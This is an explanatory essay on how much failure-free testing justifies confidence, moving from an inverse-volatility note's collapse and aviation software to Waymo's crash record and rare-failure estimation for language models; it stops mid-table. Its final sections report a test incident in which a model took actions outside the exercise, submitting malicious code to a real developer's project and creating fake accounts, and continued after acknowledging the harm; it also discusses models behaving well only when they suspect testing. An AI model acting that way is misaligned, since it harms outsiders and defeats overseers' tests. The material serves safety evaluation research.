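ETF Trends correctly identified the danger but underestimated how easily it could arise. Its rule implied that the VIX would have to rise about 200% to wipe out XIV. On 5 February the VIX rose 115%, so XIV should have lost about 58% under the rule. Until 16:00 the rule even overestimated the loss, as the VIX was up 91% by then and futures were up only 34%. It failed in the next 15 minutes, while the funds were rebalancing. The rule came from years when the funds' purchases were rarely large enough to dominate the market.

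The test still led to a sensible precaution, which was to limit the amount at stake. ETF Trends considered a portfolio with 14.2% in XIV, rebalanced monthly, and estimated that it would have lost about 24% in the 1987 crash. The estimate of the risk was wrong, but because the position was limited, the collapse of XIV would have cost the portfolio about 14% of its value, a painful but survivable loss.

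### How success and calm increased the risk

XIV earned its 2012 record as a smaller product in a different market. Trading conditions had improved in one respect by 2017, because the VIX futures market had grown from an average of about 180,000 outstanding contracts in 2011 to 590,000 in 2017, according to the BIS. But the assets of the main leveraged and inverse volatility products had reached about $4 billion by the end of 2017.

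The long calm that improved XIV's record also made it more fragile in another way, by lowering the price of futures. XIV's loss depended on the percentage rise in futures, and a given rise in points is a larger percentage of a low price. Futures rose by 14.6 points on 5 February, from 15.2 to 29.8. If they had started at 30, the same rise would have reduced XIV's value by 49% instead of 96%. At a low price, the same amount of money also corresponds to more contracts, so the funds have more to buy back.

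Credit Suisse also kept selling notes, offering 5 million more in June 2017 and another 16.3 million on 29 January 2018, a week before the collapse. It had sold at least 4.2 million of the January notes by 2 February, raising the total number of notes by 39%. If the futures market stayed the same size, XIV's part of the loop gain also rose by 39% that week, and XIV's earlier returns could not reflect this increase.

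A recent case in South Korea suggests that such funds can be harmless when they are small relative to the market but destabilising when they are large. Studies of leveraged funds in the United States had mostly found modest effects on prices. In May 2026, sixteen new funds began offering leveraged bets on Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, and within three weeks their assets had grown from 4.3 to 14 trillion won. Zhao finds that the rebalancing required in SK Hynix averaged 22.4% of the stock's daily trading. He estimates that the feedback raised the stock's annualised volatility from 100% to 137%, though this figure depends on his model.

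### Accident or manipulation?

Most researchers attribute the collapse to the funds' rebalancing. Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen (2021) attribute it to rebalancing combined with the very large market share of a few products.

Todorov supports this with a broader test, which used option prices to construct an artificial VIX future that the funds' trading did not directly affect. The gap between its price and that of the real future was strongly related to the funds' trades, and the rebalancing of leveraged and inverse funds had the largest effect. Prices on 5 February fit this pattern. By 17:10, futures had lost almost half of their gains since 16:00, which is more typical of a temporary rush to buy than of bad news about the economy.

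Traders could not limit the rise through the usual arbitrage of selling the overpriced future and buying the underlying asset, because nobody can buy the VIX itself. *High-Frequency Causality in the VIX Index and its derivatives* (2022) cites an analysis in which Vance Harwood attributes the disappearance of sellers to this loose link between the VIX and its futures, together with the buying pressure at the close.

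Set Capital and other investors allege that Credit Suisse caused the collapse on purpose. They say the bank had learned from the three near misses that its futures purchases would sharply reduce the notes' value. They allege that it then sold millions more notes, waited for volatility to jump, bought futures until XIV crossed the threshold, and made between $475 million and $542 million by redeeming the notes cheaply. Credit Suisse replied that it had traded openly to manage its risk.

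McCann and colleagues also doubt that the buying was ordinary hedging, because the bank could have traded well before or after 16:15. This argument seems weak, because the bank owed investors an amount that depended on prices at 16:15, and hedging at any other time would have exposed it to price changes in between. The volume of buying does not settle the question either, since an honest issuer hedging the same notes would also have needed about 105,000 contracts. The allegation depends mainly on what the bank knew and intended when it sold more notes.

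In 2021 the Second Circuit allowed the manipulation claim to proceed, along with claims about misleading statements in the offering documents. It upheld the dismissal of a claim that the bank had fraudulently left the frozen value uncorrected. The plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, reports in *Set Capital, et al. v. Credit Suisse Group AG, et al* that in February 2025 a judge let investors pursue the manipulation claim as a group, but did not let those who claimed losses from misrepresentations do so. The investors filed their latest complaint in March 2026. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

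### The fund that survived

XIV's main competitor was SVXY, a ProShares fund that also promised the inverse of each day's move in VIX futures. It gained more than 181% in 2017, and Harvard's endowment bought a small stake late that year, according to *Historic Vol Spike Rattles 2 Inverse VIX ETPs*. SVXY lost about 90% in the collapse, but ProShares kept it open and halved its exposure, so it now loses 0.5% when futures rise 1%, as the trading site OptionsNest explains.

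Halving a fund's exposure reduces the feedback by more than half. With L = −0.5, Zhao's formula gives purchases of 0.75xA, compared with 2xA at L = −1. If all the funds had had L = −0.5 on 5 February, the loop gain would have been about 0.24 instead of 0.65, and the initial rise of 34% would have grown to about 45%. Each fund would then have lost about 22%.

The change came too late for people who already held SVXY. After a 90% loss, its price had to rise tenfold for them to recover. France's financial regulator, the AMF, found that investors put significant new money into products linked to the VIX after the collapse, once volatility had fallen again.

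## Flight software and self-driving cars: how much failure-free use is enough

XIV's investors had a record of about 1,800 trading days, but few had asked how long a record they needed. Engineers who put computers in control of aircraft did ask, because American aviation rules set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

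The zero-failure bound requires three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a rate of at most one failure per billion hours. One computer running continuously would need about 342,000 years. A thousand computers would need 342 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

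### An even chance of another t hours

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayes' rule. Suppose that a program fails at an unknown constant rate, and that an observer starts out treating every possible rate as equally likely. The reasoning behind Laplace's rule, which gave the turkey's confidence in its next meal, then gives the chance of t more clean hours after t₀ clean hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

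A program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t₀. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. Observers would need to see it run for a billion hours without failing before they could give it an even chance of running for another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, but they also show how much an engineer would have to know. In one example, an observer must be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. To reach that confidence, the observer must have been about 46% confident before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

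The software may still be reliable. Some complex systems have performed extremely well, such as the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is difficult to know beforehand which systems will perform this well.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers normally fix bugs as they find them, so they might hope to predict a program's final reliability from its rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

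Testing exposes the most frequent bugs first, so the remaining ones take a long time to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so a cautious assessor has to ask how long the program has run without failure since its last repair.

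Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer follow the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together only about once in several billion hours. But independence is hard to verify. Butler and Finelli suppose joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would then have about a 92% chance of showing none, and engineers who saw none would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

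Experiments give good reason to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

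Civil aircraft regulators responded by leaving software out of the numerical target. They stated in their guidelines that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, and set rules for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the target came from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it should cover every cause of failure, including software.

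### Conservative Bayesian inference

Good development practice is still evidence, and Bayes' rule can combine it with a clean record, but the prior is hard to justify. An engineer may be able to defend 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, yet have no basis for saying how often the program would fail if it had one. Any guess at that rate could make the result too optimistic.

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction. Salako and Zhao's pessimistic assessor, who doubted that test results were independent, reasoned the same way.

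Take the engineer who is 90% confident that a program has no dangerous fault, and suppose that it then runs for t hours without failing. If it does have a fault, let u be the chance that it would get through t hours anyway. The chance of a failure in the next t hours is

0.1 × u(1 − u) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared in the test, while one that hardly ever causes a failure will probably stay hidden for the next t hours too. The worst case is in between, at a u of about 0.49, where the chance of failure is 2.6%. The table compares this with the risk for an observer who starts from near ignorance.

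| Length of future use | Chance of failure, near ignorance | Highest chance of failure, 90% confidence in the design |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean record | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| As long as the clean record | 50% | 2.6% |
| Ten times the clean record | 91% | 7.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 10% |

Even moderate confidence in the design makes a large difference, because a program without the fault will never fail in that way. But the aviation target remains impractical. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight could still be as high as about 1 in 2,500, and the target is at most 1 in 100 million. To reach it, the engineer would need about 39 million clean hours, or 4,500 years on one computer.

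The result also depends on where the 90% confidence comes from. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in every earlier project. By Laplace's rule, 90% confidence in the next project requires eight successes out of eight. The engineers would also have to know that all eight products met the required reliability and that the new one resembles them. Mathematical proofs that a program is correct can add confidence, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may omit something important.

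### The 275 million miles

Fatal road accidents are far more common than the failures that flight engineers worry about, so the same arithmetic gives more attainable figures for cars. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This distance comes from the zero-failure bound, as 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

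The required distance is shortest if the test has no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that to have an 80% chance of showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers, cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

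In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the report cited neither of the 1993 papers. Another participant, the engineer Phil Koopman, called the report dated. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes, Strigini defended the report's conclusion but pointed out that the calculation assumes that the car and how people use it stay the same, and that distance driven is the only evidence.

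### The driverless record in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven about the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Its cars had covered 271 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

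Waymo reports that its cars were involved in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 55. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. Chance alone could not plausibly explain this gap. The 95% range for a count of three extends to a long-run average of nearly nine crashes over that distance, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 185 for Waymo and 1,025 for human drivers.

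The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo gives these counts for the 220.6 million miles driven by March 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 13 | 340 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 6 | 81 |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 73 | 139 |
| Head-on collision in which an airbag opened | 8 | 11 |

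The difference in head-on collisions is too small to be statistically significant.

These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but the company bases them on crash reports it must file with federal regulators, and it publishes the data. Waymo researchers also put an earlier version of the figures through peer review. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

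The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, provided an outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Their crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

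Part of the reduction in injuries comes from taxis driving between fares with nobody inside to be hurt. That cannot explain most of it, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an open airbag also fell by 82%. Waymo's record is strong enough to show that, on the city streets where it operates, its cars have caused or suffered far fewer injuries and serious injuries per mile than human drivers.

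It does not establish the same for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely reach 95% confidence. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeway driving, which Waymo's figures exclude. Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistic the simulations are.

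The record also contains little evidence about other driving conditions. None of its cities gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

### Why miles can become enough evidence

Waymo's record is informative because driving produces many comparable trials. A fleet can cover millions of miles a week. A crash could happen in any of those miles, and somebody would probably notice. Human drivers provide a benchmark that researchers have measured over billions of miles.

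The size of the loss matters as much. A car crash can kill several people, but it leaves the rest of the fleet and its overseers in place, so engineers can study the crash and correct the cause. Society can therefore collect evidence about crashes by letting some of them happen, as it already does with human drivers. Minor crashes add to this evidence because they are frequent and often have the same causes as serious ones. Society could not learn this way from an accident that left nobody able to study it or correct its cause.

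A clean record is enough when the exposure is at least three divided by the highest tolerable failure rate, the conditions of use stay the same, observers would detect a failure, and no single failure could cause an unacceptable loss while the evidence accumulates.

Some failures of driverless cars do not meet these conditions. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes. An attacker who took control of a whole fleet could cause thousands of crashes at once. The 271 million miles do little to rule that out, because the relevant exposure is the number of serious break-in attempts, which may be very small. The same applies to a software fault that affects every car on the same day.

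### A software update or a new city

Kalra and Paddock's calculation applies to one unchanging system, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Strictly speaking, each new version starts with no miles. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that rate, it can rebuild the evidence about some harms much faster than about others. The table shows the shortest possible test for each harm at 95% confidence, assuming no failures.

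| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at the fleet's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.91 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million | 3.4 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

If the company updates its software more often than once every 16 months, no version will drive far enough at this pace to pass the test for deaths.

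Waymo defends combining the versions by arguing that separating them would weaken the statistics, and that safety researchers routinely combine versions of other technologies, such as automatic braking. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the technology's overall effect so far, but it can hide a bad update. If a new version were as dangerous as human drivers, it would add about one serious crash in its first week, and the overall reduction would fall only from 95% to about 93%. Waymo says it relies on a separate safety review to approve each new version.

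A new city raises a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had been in no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so the company's data show a 100% reduction in such crashes relative to human drivers in all three cities. But the cars had driven much farther in some cities than in others. If they had been as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of a clean record would have been 0.04% over 52 million miles in Los Angeles, 7% over 16 million in Austin and 29% over 5 million in Atlanta.

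After an update or a move, the old record is still evidence about a similar system, and conservative Bayesian inference can use it. Suppose that the previous version's record, simulations and a review of the changes make engineers 90% confident that a new version's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief assigns 90% probability to a death rate of exactly a tenth of the human rate and 10% to a rate just above the human rate. About 76 million miles without a death would make the engineers 95% confident that the new version is no deadlier than human drivers. The fleet could drive that far in four and a half months.

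Engineers who were only 50% confident at the start, perhaps because the new city has icy roads, would need about 300 million miles. That is more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, because engineers who interpret weak design evidence pessimistically can need a longer test than the standard calculation, which uses no prior, would give.

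## Language models that show no failures in testing

Waymo's fleet takes about 16 months to drive 275 million miles. Language models, the AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks in text, build up exposure much faster because people send them billions of queries a day. But developers must decide whether to release a model before most of those queries arrive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries.

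Much larger tests have the same problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a hypothetical case in which one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about 100. Under the zero-failure bound, a million queries without a failure rule out only failure rates above three in a million. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily.

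### One answer per question

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Most tests take only one or a few answers per request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first took one answer to each request, built from the model's most likely word at every step, and then drew 10,000 random answers.

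| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes add up over so many tries. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. Its false alarm rate must have been lower than that on Olmo-3-7B, where it flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of the requests. If the rate was about the same on the other models, false alarms explain little of the results in the first three rows.

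### Extending a line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use this randomness to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion may both produce no failures in a test, in which case a count of failures can't distinguish them.

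The forecast begins with the elicitation probability p of each query in the test set. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers. For one specific answer they can calculate it directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. They convert each p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores and compare each with the share S of queries that score higher still. In a test of 1,000 queries, that share is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 2 in 1,000 for the next. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to these ten points:

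ln S = aψ + b.

Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, ln S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

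In terms of p, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries fails once in 10⁸ answers and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Chance of failure for the riskiest query | Source |
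|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

A developer who had asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

Small probabilities add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore use the line to forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the riskiest query.

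### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries, which the researchers divided into small test sets and large sets that stood in for real use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

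Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since those 72% were each off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method usually works, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong.

Forecasts that are too low do the most harm, because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries did so 72% of the time, which suggests that typical queries are a poor guide to extreme ones.

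Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers. In some cases, no test query produced harmful information more than half the time, but a query in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those cases.

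They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, and varied the instructions that set its role. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. Where no instruction in the test set had led to a bad choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 0.14.

All these forecasts reach at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking them requires running the larger set of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, although they note that people who want to misuse a model will adapt to it.

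### A kind of query that the test set lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same forecast on prompts written by real users and labeled toxic in a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

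The difference from Jones and colleagues' 34% probably has to do with the source of the queries. In the earlier work, one model wrote all the queries on a substance from the same instructions, so they were fairly alike. Real users write many kinds of prompt, and a few kinds may be rare and unusually dangerous.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise, because the ten highest scores in a small sample depend partly on luck. With ten scores, this noise tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The second arises when the true pattern curves away from the line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, and it always makes the forecast too low.

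Better statistics cannot make up for a kind of query that is missing from the test set. Two models may respond identically to every common kind of query and differ only on a rare kind. If the test set leaves out the rare kind, both models get the same scores, so any forecasting method has to give both the same forecast, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Taleb and Pilpel's observer had the same problem, having seen no results from the second, more extreme curve.

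### Training a model to be forecastable

One proposed solution is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, researchers repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for use. They make a forecast from the small set, measure its error on the large one and adjust the model to reduce that error.

A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, because raising the scores of common prompts makes them more consistent with the scores of rare ones. In one run without protection against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of failure on new prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk.

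One test of the method used a game in which a small model has to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a larger set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not trained on, the method reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when the same model was trained only to be safer. Both kinds of training made leaks far rarer.

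The gains were much smaller on the toxic prompts. The first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version left the model almost unchanged, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and gave better forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum included the rare kinds of prompt in their training sets and tested only new sets of the same kinds. A developer can use this method against a danger that is too rare to appear in a small test but is present in a large training collection. The method would not reveal a danger missing from both.

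### Making failures common in order to count them

Researchers can also estimate the chance of failure for a single query without waiting for one to happen. Importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, draws samples from an altered system in which the event is common and then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer x counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, where p(x) is the answer's probability under the real model and q(x) is its probability under the altered one.

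Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version does so half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the real model has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, while the same number from the altered version will contain about 250. If the alteration made every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, each of those 250 counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer from the real model. The estimate for the real model is therefore 250/5,000 harmful answers in 500, or 1 in 10,000.

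Angell and colleagues create the altered version by comparing a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding the difference to that activity while the model writes. To keep the altered version close to the original, they mix the two or switch back to the original after the first few words. They could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not apply to another.

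Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, aim to estimate the probability of much rarer events. They point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful output to build their altered version, and that finding these can be as hard as the original problem. Yang and colleagues instead retrain the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tried this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For a group of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for retraining.

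They could verify those results because they chose events, such as the appearance of particular words, whose true probability they could estimate another way. The probability of most harmful behaviour can't be checked like this. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Even so, with 128 answers from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

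The method can underestimate risk when the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose a model can fail in two equally likely ways and the altered version has learned only one of them. Almost every estimate will be about half the true risk. Very rarely, the other failure will appear and receive an enormous weight, which makes the method correct on average. The estimates therefore have a peso problem of their own, and a series of consistent estimates is not enough to rule it out.

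Importance sampling also requires the researcher to name the failure beforehand. Schwarzer and Niekum add that researchers using it deliberately produce many failures, which may be dangerous if the system can act in the world.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes it. One reason is that an AI system with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Such a system would probably, on rare occasions, mistake a test for real use and act harmfully. Testers might never encounter such a case, but a good enough estimate of its probability would still distinguish the system from a harmless one.

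The group's example is a detector that labels an action catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If researchers could find the feature inside the model that produces each extreme, and each feature was active 1% of the time, they could multiply the 20 probabilities to get (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not feasibly measure a probability that small.

That multiplication assumes the features are independent. If a single situation switches on all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. Aircraft engineers had the same difficulty with separately written programs that failed on the same inputs. The group's more general method tracks the distribution of a model's internal activity from layer to layer, so it can account for some of these dependencies. In the group's experiments, however, the method had not yet done better than importance sampling. The group also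 had no reliable detector for catastrophic actions, which every version of the proposal needs.

### Agents that keep their progress

Many language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Because an agent rarely completes a whole dangerous task in testing, evaluators often start it at each step separately. The four-step example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues is based on such a test. Its 1% limit held for 169 attempts if failure erased progress, but for only 10 if progress was kept.

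The record contains 40 failures, ten at each step. At their confidence level of 97.5%, and assuming all steps are equally hard, it is compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% per step, since 0.912⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. At that success rate, the chance that any given four consecutive attempts all succeed is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. A series of B attempts contains B − 3 sets of four consecutive attempts, so the total risk is at most (B − 3)/17,000. This bound reaches 1% at about 169 attempts.

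An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes in total, however many failures come between them. If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of success, the agent's chance of getting all four is 0.8% in 10 attempts, 1.2% in 11, and over 99.9% in 169.

The number of tests needed depends just as sharply on whether failure erases progress. To support the same limit for 1,000 attempts, their formula requires 16 clean trials at each step if it does and about 1,300 if it does not. An agent that saves its files as it works is closer to the second case.

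Both calculations assume that the agent's chance of success at a step never exceeds the rate in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. Suppose an agent finds a trick in one campaign out of ten and then succeeds at everything. Separate tests of two steps would each show a 10% success rate. That suggests a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 10%.

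### The July 2026 incident

All of these methods also assume that a model behaves in use as it does under test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally obtained evidence about this in July 2026, when it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 an exercise that involved breaking into a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests are deliberately permissive: the model has internet access, and some safety filters are turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

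In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project and created fake accounts to push for it to be accepted. The developer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

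Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that moment for AISI without internet access. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the model periodically continues from a summary of its work. They edited this summary to add evidence that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model carry on. They also asked it directly about the situation.

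After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But its behaviour did not change, and with 16 edits it continued the attack in all 25 replays. It still continued in 3 of 25 when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

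A developer who tested these models only with questions could therefore have seen a nearly perfect record. Those tests would have given the failure that mattered little chance to occur, because it appeared when the model was deep in a difficult task.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

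| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
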